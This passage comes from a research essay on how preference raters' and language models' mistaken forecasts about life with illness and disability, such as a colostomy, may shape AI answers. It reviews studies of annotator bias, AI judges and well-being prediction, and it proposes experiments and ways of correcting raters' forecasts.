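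Groups of raters do share biases. Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, examined ratings of Wikipedia comments and found that native English speakers labelled 16.9% of comments as toxic, compared with 11.8% for non-native speakers. Raters over 30 labelled more comments as toxic than younger raters did. Two related datasets, on personal attacks and aggression, showed differences in the same direction. Averaging over more raters from the same group would not have removed these differences.

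The most relevant comparison for disability comes from Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha's *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024). They collected 175 ableist comments (ones that demean disabled people) and 25 non-ableist comments, and asked 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled Americans to rate up to ten each. On a ten-point scale, disabled people rated the ableist comments 7.07 for toxicity and 7.15 for ableism on average, while non-disabled people rated them 6.01 and 6.19. The two groups rated the non-ableist comments almost identically, so the non-disabled raters were not simply more lenient overall.

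In this study, outsiders saw *less* harm in ableist comments than disabled people did, whereas outsiders who forecast life with a physical illness tend to see more harm in it than the people living with it do. These findings are compatible because one is about comments and the other is about illness. About two-thirds of the ableist comments were implicit, such as praise for being brave enough to live with a disability. A rater who expects a colostomy to bring misery might also fail to notice when an answer is condescending about it, and both mistakes would favour the gloomy answer B. It is plausible that raters make both mistakes, but the study did not test this.

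Outsiders can also see more harm than insiders do. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts that mentioned one of eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. Half the ratings for each post came from members of the group. Insiders and outsiders disagreed on the toxicity of 27.5% of the posts, and outsiders were more often the ones who saw harm. For posts about Asian people, insiders more often saw harm where outsiders did not. None of the eight groups was defined by disability.

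*STAR* (2024) found the opposite overall pattern in dialogues in which testers tried to make language models break rules about hate speech and stereotypes. Members of the group concerned judged that the model had broken a rule in 45% of cases, compared with 30% for outsiders. When the researchers analyzed each rule separately, the difference was statistically significant only for hate speech, at 50% for group members and 41% for outsiders.

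*Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2024) compared insiders' and outsiders' labels for 29 groups in a larger set of about 136,000 hate-speech labels. The labels differed significantly for 16 groups. Insiders flagged more hate than outsiders for ten of these groups and less for six. Most of the differences were mild, but those for older people, transgender people and Mormons were considerable.

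Together, these studies suggest that we cannot infer the direction of outsiders' errors about one group from their errors about another. The evidence on well-being fits this, since outsiders seem to overestimate how much dialysis lowers well-being and underestimate how much depression does.

Only some of this research tests whether differences between raters affect a trained model. In *Whose Preferences?*, Agis Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) showed 1,000 people pairs of often toxic comments that mentioned different groups, and asked whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one and keep the other. Answers varied with participants' age, politics and education. When the researchers trained *classifiers*, models that sort text into categories, on the answers of different groups of participants, the classifiers' behaviour varied too.

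That is direct evidence that a difference between raters can survive training. But a classifier trained on one group's answers did not usually predict that group better than the other classifiers did. All of them predicted certain groups well, such as people aged 38 and over. Changing the raters may therefore change a model without making it match the new raters much better.

### Datasets that leave disability out

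Existing datasets usually can't be used to compare disabled raters' choices with everyone else's, because they don't record who has a disability. The hate-speech data that Giorgi and colleagues used includes 4,719 labels for posts about disabled people, sorted by type of disability. It also records the annotators' age, gender, race, religion, sexuality, education, income and politics, but not whether they are disabled.

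Many datasets record even less. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found that 78 of them, more than half, reported nothing about their annotators' demographics. The attributes it lists for the rest include age, gender, language and nationality, but not disability. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) describes having limited information about who annotates the preference data used to train reward models.

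Even when disabled people supply data, others may label it. *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (2026) gives the example of VizWiz, a large dataset supplied by blind people and people with low vision. Sighted crowd workers labelled it. The dataset's creators judged a label's accuracy by whether those workers agreed with one another, so a mistake that most sighted people make would be counted as accurate.

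Researchers could instead test for misprediction by starting from the reward model. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) audits seven reward models, and its materials include nine disability labels, such as deaf people, autistic people and people with cerebral palsy. But to find a forecasting error, researchers would need pairs of answers in which one leads to life with a condition and the other to life without it, and measurements of how people in each situation fare.

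### When disabled annotators disagree

The worked case assumes that affected raters share no error of their own. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) gives reason to doubt that affected people agree even about which answers are harmful. The Microsoft researchers ran five workshops with more than 100 disabled people and used the findings to draw up twelve categories of harm. They then wrote 175 prompts, collected answers from three language models, and had two of four annotators judge whether each of the 525 answers was harmful. The annotators had experience of mobility impairments, neurodiversity, mental illness or low vision.

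The two annotators disagreed about 143 answers, or 27.2%. Their average agreement was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was lowest for pity or glorification, at 0.09, and for answers that ignored a relevant disability, at 0.18. They agreed much more about physical danger, such as when a model told a blind person to touch a hot pan to check an egg.

Pity is the category closest to the colostomy question. If disabled annotators hardly agree about which answers are pitying, a reward model trained on their choices might learn little about pity beyond noise. That would be better than learning a shared mistake, but the model still wouldn't learn what affected people want, because they want different things.

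Disability may also be too broad a category. When the annotators rated the prompts themselves, each gave the highest harm ratings to the categories that matched their own disability. None of the authors was deaf or hard of hearing, so for prompts about deafness they relied on workshop participants and published research. A wheelchair user who has never had a colostomy is likewise an outside rater on the colostomy question.

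A fifth person settled the disputed cases, judging 57 answers harmful and 86 safe. This person was an expert in provoking models into failures but had no experience of disability. Kim and colleagues report that this person flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose own experience matched the category. With so few annotators, individual judgment could account for much of that difference. DisaBench also measured harm in an answer's text, so two annotators who disagreed about whether the answer was pitying might still agree about how the user's life would go.

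### How AI judges could carry the same error

Replacing human raters with an AI judge would remove the error only if the judge made better forecasts. Shapira and colleagues argue that their results support using feedback from explicit rules or AI models, which might avoid annotators' biases. This argument makes sense for sycophancy, because the judge can be given a rule against rewarding agreement with a false claim. It is less convincing for misprediction, because even a judge that follows its rules perfectly has to forecast how the user's life will go.

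The judge might learn a false forecast from its training text or directly from human ratings. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) states that judges trained on human evaluations inevitably inherit the biases in those evaluations. The claim is reasonable, but "inevitably" is too strong without an experiment that traces a particular bias from the ratings to the judge.

A few examples in an AI judge's instructions can be enough to change its verdicts. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) gave a judge sample verdicts before asking it to accept or reject answers in two question-answering datasets. When most of the samples were acceptances, the judge accepted 86% of answers in one dataset (29.5 percentage points above the human consensus) and 83% in the other (19.5 points above). When most were rejections, its acceptance rate stayed within 2.5 points of the consensus.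 An outsider who chooses the examples could therefore influence a judge, but the effect may depend on whether most of them are acceptances or rejections. The experiment varied only the balance of verdicts, not beliefs about anyone's life.

The study of ableist comments provides some evidence about whose judgments AI models resemble. Phutane and colleagues asked four models from 2024 to rate the same comments. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude rated the ableist comments as significantly less toxic than disabled people did, and their ratings did not differ significantly from those of non-disabled people. Llama's ratings were closer to disabled people's.

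The pattern changed when the researchers asked about ableism instead. GPT-4 and Llama gave ratings similar to disabled people's, Claude's were higher, and only Gemini's were clearly lower. For these models, which are now old, the wording of the question affected whose view their ratings resembled. An AI judge asked only which answer is more helpful might therefore adopt the outsiders' view, even if it would recognise the problem when asked about disability specifically.

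Instructing a judge to play an affected person may not help much. Giorgi and colleagues had a language model relabel all 136,000 items while playing annotators with the same age, gender, religion and other recorded attributes as the real ones. Labelling differed significantly in 900 of 1,950 combinations of annotator group and target group among the human annotators, but in only 65 among the simulated ones. Where both showed a difference, the direction and strength of the simulated difference were almost unrelated to those of the human one. The model was small by current standards, and disability was not among the attributes it played.

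An AI judge could also make the error more uniform. In the human pool, a third of the picks went to the better answer, partly because raters are inconsistent and partly because a few had lived with a colostomy. A judge that valued accepting the colostomy at 0.55 and refusing it at 0.70, and always picked the higher value, would choose B every time. Human checks might not catch this. Munir and colleagues describe a shift from people writing labels to people checking a model's labels, and report that the checkers tend to confirm any plausible suggestion. If the checkers are outsiders too, B will probably look plausible to them.

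One advantage of a single judge over thousands of raters is that developers can test its predictions directly. They can have it forecast life satisfaction three years after a colostomy, compare the forecast with surveys of people who have one, and see whether its choices change when they give it the survey figure.

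## What language models predict about other people's lives

If AI models have learned people's misjudgments about how others' lives go, their predictions should contain similar errors. To test this, researchers have given models descriptions of real people, asked how satisfied those people are with their lives, and compared the predictions with the people's own answers. In one large test, four models predicted a larger drop in life satisfaction from poor health than the survey data showed. But in another study, models described disabled people too cheerfully, so the errors are not always pessimistic. It is also hard to attribute any of these errors to raters, because models learn about illness from a vast amount of text before raters see any of their answers.

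### Predicting strangers' life satisfaction

In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being—But Not Equally Everywhere*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 World Values Survey respondents from each of 64 countries and turned each person's answers into a short profile that covered, among other things, age, income, work, health and how free the person felt. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 then predicted each person's life satisfaction from these profiles.

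The models' predictions were off by an average of 1.57 to 1.80 points. A simple statistical formula was off by 1.37, but it had the advantage of being fitted to other people's answers in the same survey. The models were least accurate for people who were dissatisfied with their lives.

How much weight the models gave to each part of a profile matters more here than their overall accuracy. To measure these weights, the researchers ran the same regression on the real answers and on each model's predictions. A regression estimates, for example, how much less satisfied people in poor health are than people in very good health with the same income, age and so on. People in poor health were less satisfied, but all four models overestimated the gap. They also overestimated the harm of unemployment, and they gave too little weight to income and to how free people felt.

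The health result looks like the pessimism that outsiders show about dialysis. But the paper describes it in words and on a chart without giving a number, so it is hard to tell whether the models' predictions were slightly or much too pessimistic. A small part of the error may come from a difference in scales, because the researchers asked the models for a score from 0 to 10, while survey respondents had used a scale from 1 to 10. The wider scale could make every gap look about 11% larger (10 ÷ 9 ≈ 1.11).

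Respondents in "poor health" were those who rated their own health as poor. Unhappy people may rate their health lower, in which case the survey gap overstates how much illness lowers satisfaction, and the models predicted an even larger gap. But the profiles didn't name any illness. Someone who has adapted to a colostomy might well call their health good, so the study can't show what the models would predict for that person.

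These models are now old. In September 2026, one of the researchers repeated the exercise with 93,901 survey respondents and six newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) does not settle whether the health error persists, because the new profiles did not include self-rated health and neither the paper nor its supplement estimates an effect of health.

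The older models' error about health may not persist in newer models, since the error about income changed direction. The older models underestimated how much satisfaction rises with income, while all six newer models slightly overestimated it. The newer models predicted a rise of 0.24 to 0.28 points for each step on a ten-step income scale, when the real rise was 0.22. The comparison is loose because the two studies used somewhat different profiles.

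The newer study's main finding is that the models' predictions underestimated how much life satisfaction varies between people. Among people at the same income level, the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of actual life satisfaction averaged 2.17 points. For the models' predictions, it ranged from 0.86 to 1.64, which is 24% to 60% lower.

Some narrowing is unavoidable, because two people with identical profiles may differ widely in how satisfied they are, but the best guess for both is the same number. If the profiles explained a quarter of the variance in people's answers, the best possible predictions from them would have half the real spread, measured as standard deviation, since √0.25 = 0.5. Powdthavee found that standard statistical formulas also narrowed the spread. The narrowing alone is therefore not evidence that the models have learned something false about anyone.

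A model that gets the average right could still mislead a user. Suppose people with a colostomy average 6.4 out of 10 for life satisfaction, with many at 4 and many at 9. A model that predicts a 6 for nearly all of them is right about the average, but its answer would give a user little idea of how badly or how well things might go. The models in the study often misjudged how many people at a given income level were very satisfied or very dissatisfied. They were better at predicting which groups vary most. For instance, all six correctly predicted that satisfaction varies more among unemployed people than among people with jobs.

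### Choosing between two lives

Life satisfaction measures experienced utility. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, tested something closer to decision utility by asking which of two lives people would choose. They wrote 28 stories, each telling a whole life in a few paragraphs, and varied details such as income and age at death. About 2,900 Americans read pairs of these stories and picked the life they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4 chose from the same pairs.

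Two people who read about the same pair of lives chose the same one 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a randomly chosen person about 66% of the time, or 68% when it reasoned before answering. Much of this advantage comes from GPT-5.4 being more consistent than people. When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74% of the time. After allowing for this inconsistency, the researchers estimate that GPT-5.4 picked the life most people truly preferred in 86% of pairs without reasoning and 92% with it, though both estimates have wide margins of error.

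The model predicts people's choices impressively well, but that doesn't make its predictions a good measure of how lives go. If most people overestimate how bad an illness is, a model that matches the majority will reproduce that error. Abdel Haq and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet tell whether the model has recovered people's preferences or copied their systematic biases.

The stories varied in details such as health. In a quarter of the pairs, one story included a sentence saying that the person had been in good health until their final illness. This sentence affected GPT-5.4's choices 4.69 times as much as it affected people's, or 3.59 times as much when the model used reasoning.

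People answered more erratically than the model did, which makes every detail seem to matter less to them. Comparing the effect of the health sentence with the effect of income removes this problem, because erratic answers weaken both equally. Income affected the model 1.27 times as much as it affected people, or 0.89 times with reasoning. Relative to income, then, the model gave good health about four times the weight that people did:

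4.69 ÷ 1.27 ≈ 3.7 without reasoning

3.59 ÷ 0.89 ≈ 4.0 with reasoning

The human figure is too imprecise for this to be strong evidence that GPT-5.4 overrates good health. The margin of error is so wide that the health sentence may have had no effect on people, or an effect nearly four times as large as the estimate, which would be similar to its effect on the model. A study that put the sentence in every pair could give a much clearer answer.

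The researchers also told the model about the person whose choice it was predicting, including their age, sex, marital status, number of children and attitudes to things like risk and hardship. This barely improved its predictions. A user who mentions their age and family when asking about surgery may therefore get advice that is hardly tailored to them.

### Cheerful posts and flattering comments

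When models write about disability instead of scoring it, the results look very different. In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) asked GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral to imagine being a disabled person and introduce themselves on social media. Some prompts named a condition, such as blindness, cerebral palsy or depression. They compared the 1,080 resulting posts with about 1,250 that disabled people had written on Reddit.

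A program that scores the emotional tone of words rated more than 96% of each model's posts positive and 53% of the Reddit posts negative. The models wrote about community, gratitude and their "journey", while the Reddit users wrote about pain, doctors, school and jobs. Another program found signs of depression in nearly half of the Reddit posts but in none of GPT-4o mini's, even when the model was playing someone with depression.

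These figures probably exaggerate how unrealistic the models were. People often go to Reddit for advice or to complain, so their posts are likely to be gloomier than their lives. Introductions on social media also tend to be cheerful. When the researchers asked the models to write as "a person", without mentioning disability, almost all the posts were positive too.

The posts about disability were slightly gloomier than the posts by "a person". They contained more words associated with sadness, fewer associated with joy, and less about careers and leisure. So the models made disabled people sound happier than Reddit users do, but less happy than "a person".

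Models seem to make gloomier predictions when asked for scores. Bombieri and colleagues describe an earlier study by two of the same researchers, in which models filled in a survey as if they were disabled people. Their answers gave these imaginary people less education, lower incomes and lower life satisfaction. The researchers regard this as stereotyping, but disabled people in the UK do report lower satisfaction on average, so the models' answers on satisfaction are wrong only if they exaggerate the gap.

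A chatbot might therefore write warmly about life with a colostomy and still rank that life far below the alternative when it recommends a treatment. Nobody would notice this from the tone of its answers, so researchers would have to collect its prose, predicted scores and recommendations for the same cases.

The models' cheerfulness may also make them worse at recognising condescension. In Phutane and colleagues' study of ableist comments, one comment told an autistic person to think of autism as a gift that makes people smart. Disabled people rated its toxicity 9.67 out of 10, while GPT-4 rated it 3.80. One post that Gemini wrote while playing an autistic person similarly claimed that autism had given the writer unique talents. An autistic person may say this about themselves without offending anyone, but a chatbot that says it to a user could easily sound patronising.

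Models can also rate comments as ableist when disabled people don't. Another comment in the study objected to a common word for people with dwarfism, explaining that it is a slur. Disabled people rated the comment 1.33 for ableism because it was objecting to the slur, but Claude rated it 6.6. Claude also rated the truly ableist comments higher than disabled people did (8.23 against 7.15 on average), while Gemini rated them lower (5.49). If these models judged answers for a preference dataset, Gemini might accept condescending answers and Claude might penalise frank answers about discrimination.

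### Answers that assume no disability

Predicting how a disabled person's life will go requires an accurate picture of that life. Two studies suggest that language models often get this picture wrong, though both studies have weaknesses.

*AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) tested 21 models on 234 everyday questions and nine further versions of each, one per type of disability. For example, one question was how parents can support a child's education at home, and another version was about a child with a vision impairment. An AI judge scored the answers. Depending on the model, the answer to the disability version was clearly worse in 23% to 57% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, sometimes suggested wheelchair access for people with visual impairments and Braille for people with hearing impairments.

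The disability versions also got answers with a more negative tone in 50% to 62% of cases, but nearly half would be more negative even if tone varied at random. The tool that measured tone also scores mostly individual words, so it may count a helpful answer as negative because it discusses practical difficulties. The mix-ups between disabilities are better evidence of a problem, because they are mistakes regardless of tone.

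*Common Sense or Ableism?* (Halevy, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) looks for similar assumptions in the "common sense" questions that developers use to test models. One question is what a light breakfast before work helps someone avoid, and the official answer is a full stomach. Someone with long COVID, which often causes digestive problems, might be more worried about indigestion. Five of the researchers, some of whom had autism, long COVID or impaired vision, checked 900 questions for official answers that were very unlikely to be true for a person with one of these conditions.

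About 15.5% of the questions were flagged by at least one researcher with the relevant condition. But two researchers with the same condition rarely flagged the same questions, and both flagged at most 2% of the questions in any set. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 and GPT-5 then tried to identify the flagged questions. Their accuracy ranged from 36% to 59%, on a measure where guessing gives 50%. The models did little better when the researchers told them the person had a disability and checked whether they changed their answers in the right cases.

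These low scores are hard to interpret because the models were scored on matching labels on which the people themselves disagreed. The study gives stronger evidence that the tests contain such assumptions than that the models can't recognise them. If a model gives the answer that suits someone with long COVID, the test will count it as wrong.

### Why raters may not be to blame

A model's predictions about life with an illness could come from several stages of its training. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of web pages, books and other text. This produces a *base model*, which can continue a piece of writing but isn't yet a useful chatbot. Engineers then tune it with example answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), feedback from AI judges and rules about safety. People without a colostomy have written novels, news stories and forum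 posts about how awful it must be to have one, so a base model could overestimate how bad life with a colostomy is before any rater has compared two answers.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues attribute the models' errors to their training text. They point out that the predictions were least accurate for countries where fewer people use the internet, which presumably contribute less of that text. This supports their explanation of why accuracy differs between countries, but it does little to explain why the models exaggerated the harm of poor health.

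They also tested how models extend what they have read by giving them fake research papers. These claimed, for example, that people who hear unicorn voices are more satisfied with life and that people with a dinosaur companion are less satisfied. The models then predicted the life satisfaction of people with other odd habits, such as detecting whispers from fairy friends, whose descriptions fell between the two in wording. The predictions of GPT, Gemma and Llama changed gradually from one end of the series to the other, although the papers did not cover the habits in between. Claude's predictions changed much less.

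So a model may apply a claim about one thing to others that only sound similar. This could explain how pessimistic writing about cancer surgery might affect predictions about colostomies and, if models generalise from training as they did from the fake papers, how raters' pessimistic choices about colostomies might affect answers about feeding tubes. The experiment therefore doesn't favour either the writing or the raters' choices as the cause.

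Bombieri and colleagues suggest that web text taught the models to associate disability with negative emotions, while RLHF and safety measures made the models' posts so positive. They didn't test either idea. If they are right about RLHF, raters or the guidelines they follow may be offsetting some of the negativity in the web text, at least in tone. That would be the opposite of what happens in the colostomy example.

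GPT-5.4's choices between life stories are just as hard to trace. Abdel Haq and colleagues tested only tuned models, because a base model may not give a usable answer when asked to pick A or B. They leave open how much the tuning contributed to the choices.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

Researchers could usefully compare versions of the same model from different stages of training by giving each version pairs of profiles that differ only in whether the person has had a colostomy for three years. Powdthavee varied income in the same way, giving Claude Sonnet 5 the same 2,000 profiles at each of ten income levels, and predicted satisfaction rose by 0.15 points per step.

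A base model may not follow an instruction to give a score, but it can complete a sentence such as "On a scale from 0 to 10, this person's life satisfaction is". Researchers could use the probability it assigns to each number to calculate an average score, then repeat this with the later versions of the model.

Suppose that a colostomy really lowers satisfaction by 0.6 points, as in the earlier invented example. The base model predicts a loss of 1.9, the version tuned on example answers predicts 1.8, and the version after RLHF predicts 2.4. The final error divides up as follows:

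final prediction − real loss = error from pretraining + change from example answers + change from RLHF

2.4 − 0.6 = (1.9 − 0.6) + (1.8 − 1.9) + (2.4 − 1.8)

1.8 = 1.3 − 0.1 + 0.6

Most of the error would then come from the text, and a third would come from RLHF. If RLHF had instead lowered the predicted loss to 1.0, it would have corrected most of the error.

This comparison can show when an error appeared, but not whether raters' forecasts caused it. RLHF also teaches the model a style and reflects the company's guidelines, and its data may include judgments from AI models. Any of these could change the model's predictions.

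To isolate the raters' effect, researchers could ask both affected people and outsiders to compare the same pairs of answers, then fit one reward model to each group's picks. If both reward models started from the same language model and learned from the same number of picks, pretraining could not explain a consistent difference between them.

The formula from the previous section predicts the size of the difference. In that section's example, answer A leads the user to accept the colostomy, and its advantage over answer B would be 1.25 points larger with affected raters than with outsiders. This is the outsiders' error (0.25) multiplied by how reliably raters pick the answer they think is better (5).

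The gap should almost disappear when both answers leave the user with a colostomy, because the outsiders' error then affects both ratings equally. If it doesn't, the groups probably differ in something else, such as the tone they like.

Affected people might also have different values from outsiders. For instance, they might care more about survival than about an intact body. Researchers could check this by including several health conditions. If mistaken forecasts explain the gap, outsiders' choices should be too pessimistic about dialysis but too optimistic about depression, in line with the studies of patients. A general difference in values would be unlikely to reverse between conditions in this way. Researchers could also ask every rater to forecast the user's life satisfaction and see whether the raters with the least accurate forecasts account for most of the gap.

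Detecting a difference on a single pair of answers would usually take about 40 independent picks from each group if the error is 0.25, and about 1,000 if it is 0.05. Fitting a reward model that works on new questions would require many more pairs, and finding enough people who have lived with each condition might be harder than paying them.

A third reward model, trained only on raters' choices about unrelated subjects such as coding, would help show what the language model had already learned. If this reward model also scored A well below B, some of the pessimism would have been present before anyone rated an answer about illness.

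Finally, researchers could train two copies of the same chatbot, one with each group's reward model, then ask both the colostomy question and have them predict how satisfied the user will be in three years. If the copy trained on outsiders' picks advised against the colostomy more often than the other copy did, and predicted a worse life with a colostomy, the researchers would have traced the misprediction from the raters to the chatbot's answers.

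## Helping raters make better predictions

A company can try to correct raters' forecasts without replacing the raters. Psychologists have tested several methods on students and members of the public, and AI researchers have tested two more on language models, but nobody appears to have tried any of them on people who rate answers about illness. The results so far support telling raters how other people have fared more than asking them to think harder.

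### Exercises in thinking about adaptation

If people forget that they would adapt, one remedy is to remind them. Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2005) tried this in *The impact of considering adaptation in health state valuation*, an online survey of 359 people that used the *person trade-off*. In this method, someone who thinks saving 125 people with paraplegia is as good as saving 100 healthy people values life with paraplegia at 0.8, where full health is 1. Some respondents considered patients who already had paraplegia, and others considered patients who would survive but become paraplegic. Half of each group first did an exercise on their own ability to adapt, thinking about bad events in general and then about paraplegia.

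The exercise raised the value people placed on life with both existing and new paraplegia. Chance alone would produce increases that large about 3% of the time for existing paraplegia and 5% for new, so the evidence is modest. The exercise also brought the two values within 2% of each other, which fits the idea that outsiders tend to picture the onset of a disability rather than the life that follows.

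The same researchers did not find the effect in a larger study, *Considering adaptation in preference elicitations* (2008). People who had done the exercise gave much the same scores as people who had not. The 1,117 American respondents valued four conditions using either the time trade-off or the *standard gamble*, in which people say how great a risk of death they would accept for a chance of a cure. A conference presentation of the study (2005) gives average scores of 0.74 for a colostomy, 0.73 for paraplegia, 0.79 for severe pain and 0.84 for an amputation below the knee.

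Damschroder and colleagues suspect that thinking about adaptation changes how people expect a condition to feel, but not how much they would give up to avoid it. In their earlier research, this exercise had also raised scores on a simple rating scale. If they are right, the exercise could correct a rater's prediction without changing which answer the rater picks, because choosing between the colostomy answers partly means weighing survival against an intact body.

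That explanation doesn't fit all the results, since the person trade-off is also a trade and the exercise did affect it. Perhaps people respond differently when their own lives are at stake. In the person trade-off they judged other people's lives, as raters do, whereas in the other two methods they said what they would sacrifice themselves.

Some people said during the exercise that a condition would become more upsetting over time, and they gave it lower scores. They may have been more pessimistic to begin with, so this doesn't show that the exercise did any harm.

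A different exercise asks people to think about other parts of their lives. Wilson and Gilbert describe research in which football fans made less extreme predictions of how they would feel about a win or loss after thinking carefully about everything else that would demand their attention. This exercise looks less promising for illness, where the evidence for the focusing illusion is weaker.

Asking raters to simulate a disability, for example by wearing a colostomy bag for an afternoon, would probably make their forecasts worse. Silverman, Gwinn and Van Boven (2015), in *Stumbling in Their Shoes*, found that such simulations lowered people's opinion of what disabled people can do. The simulations draw attention to the first difficulties of becoming disabled, which makes adaptation seem less likely. Nario-Redmond, Gospodinov and Cobb (2017), in *Crip for a day*, tested two disability-awareness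 simulations and likewise warned that they may strengthen stereotypes.

### Asking instead of imagining

Telling raters to put themselves in the user's place may not improve their predictions. In 25 experiments, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) found that such instructions did not make people more accurate at judging someone else's thoughts, feelings and attitudes (*Perspective Mistaking*, as reported by Nautilus in *Taking Another Person's Perspective Doesn't Help You Understand Them*). *Through a looking glass, darkly*, a review of research on how people read other minds, suggests that the most widely effective method is to get the other person's view directly. It also reports that people mostly can't tell when they are using a method that works, so a rater's confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

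Raters can't usually question the user, but they can read what other people in the same position have reported. In *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, Gilbert and colleagues (2009) asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. According to Time, some saw the man's photograph and a profile with details such as his age, hometown and favourite film. Others saw only a score out of 100 for how much another woman had enjoyed a date with him. The women who saw only the score made better predictions.

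The speed-dating result comes from only 25 women, but a second experiment, in which 88 students predicted how they would feel about an evaluation by a peer, had a similar result. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) reports that accuracy improved by 30 to 60 percent. Participants nevertheless expected information about the event to help more than another person's reaction. Follow-up work, described in a National Science Foundation grant report, found that people also trusted reports from friends more than reports from strangers, although both were equally useful. Their equal usefulness is encouraging for preference rating, where all the reports would come from strangers.

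A speed date is very different from years with a colostomy, and the participants were predicting their own feelings. One person's report may also be a poor guide to someone else's life. Suppose that people with a colostomy average 6.4 out of 10 for life satisfaction, with a standard deviation of 2, and that an outsider predicts 4.6 for all of them. The typical error in predicting a particular user (the root mean square) would be:

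Outsider's guess: √(1.8² + 2²) ≈ 2.7

One random person's report: √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8

Average of five random reports: √(2² ÷ 5 + 2²) ≈ 2.2

On these invented figures, a rater who used a single report as the forecast would do slightly worse than the outsider, while using five reports would help. But even single reports could improve the training data if each rater read a different one. Some raters would then be too optimistic and others too pessimistic, instead of all being too pessimistic, so pooling their picks would no longer preserve a shared mistake. If every rater read the same moving account, whatever was unusual about it would skew all their predictions in the same way.

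The company would therefore have to draw the reports at random. If it hand-picked reports about marathon runners with colostomies, raters would go from too pessimistic to too optimistic. Reports from volunteers might have the same effect, if contented people are more willing to write about their lives.

How long ago the person had surgery also matters. Peeters, Smith and colleagues (2009), in *Newly disabled patients expect to adapt to their condition*, surveyed 67 people who had recently received a colostomy. On average, these patients rated their general health at 2.78 and expected it to rise by 0.35 by the next survey, but it rose by only 0.05. A rater who has learned only that "people adapt" could make the same mistake and prefer an answer that promises a quick recovery.

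Peeters and colleagues also found that patients remembered their earlier well-being as lower than they had reported at the time. Reports for raters should therefore describe how the person is doing now, with separate reports from people in their first months.

### Showing the outcome before the pick

Liang and colleagues propose showing evaluators what happened after the advice, so that they no longer have to predict it. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and testing bad advice on real people would be unethical, so their method, *hindsight simulation*, has a language model make up a plausible outcome. In their shopping test, it works like this:

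1. A simulated shopper who needs, for example, a television with 8K resolution asks the chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see a table of their features, but the shopper can't.
2. The shopper buys one of the products or leaves without buying anything.
3. A language model acting as the *world model* simulates what happens next. With *partial hindsight*, the shopper learns only some of the facts, such as whether the television has 8K resolution. With *oracle hindsight*, the shopper learns all of them.
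4. An evaluator, played by a language model, compares two of these episodes with their outcomes in view and picks the better service.
5. Engineers train the chatbot on the picks, as they would in ordinary RLHF.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses, with 10,000 training comparisons for each. In the shopping test, a small chatbot called Llama 2 7B averaged a real score of −0.71 after training on immediate ratings and 0.18 after training with partial hindsight. When the much weaker Llama 2 7B did the simulating itself, the score was still 0.12, so the simulator didn't have to be especially accurate for the method to help.

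The researchers also had 200 people shop with a chatbot trained either on immediate ratings or with hindsight. Right after the conversation, the two groups were about equally satisfied, averaging 3.74 out of 5 with the immediate-ratings chatbot and 3.69 with the hindsight chatbot. After buyers learned whether their purchase met their needs, average satisfaction fell to 2.65 in the first group but was 3.71 in the second. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% in the first group and 23% in the second.

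These are large improvements, but shopping is unusually easy to simulate because a table records details such as whether a television has 8K resolution. A world model would have to predict how a user will feel three years after surgery, which no table records, and it may have learned from the same gloomy writing as the raters. The four older models that exaggerated the effect of poor health on life satisfaction would have been risky simulators for this purpose.

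The earlier worked case shows how little a biased simulator would help. Accepting the colostomy was worth 0.80 to the user and refusing it was worth 0.70, but outsiders undervalued life with a colostomy by 0.25, so only 32% picked answer A. Suppose that raters now believe a simulated outcome that undervalues it by 0.20:

σ(5 × [0.80 − 0.20 − 0.70]) = σ(−0.50) = 37.8%

Most raters would still pick the worse answer. The simulator's error would have to fall below 0.10 before a majority picked A. The simulation could also mislead raters who have lived with a colostomy. Without it, 62% of them would pick A, but if they trusted it over their own experience, that would fall to 38% too.

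A safer version would take its outcomes from follow-up surveys of real patients. The world model would only have to find patients similar to the user, and the rater could see how several of them were doing, including those doing badly. The surveys would need to include people who refused the operation, and comparing them with people who had it could still mislead the rater if the two groups' cancers had been different from the start.

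### Giving the findings to a model

A company that uses an AI judge could include research findings in the judge's instructions. Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested a similar correction on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but for geography rather than illness. The model had predicted that people in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe were about as satisfied with their lives as similar people in the United States, or more satisfied, but the survey showed that they were considerably less satisfied. The researchers gave the model one general finding, that people in sub-Saharan Africa tend to be less satisfied with their lives than people in most other parts of the world.

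The model then predicted lower satisfaction in all four countries than in the United States. Its errors for those four countries shrank substantially, but it remained too optimistic. Its predictions also changed for people in ten countries outside the region, including Mexico and Japan, and the finding may have altered how much weight it gave to personal characteristics such as income and health. These side effects might be larger in other models, because the researchers had chosen Claude for generalising more cautiously than the others from the fake papers about unicorn voices.

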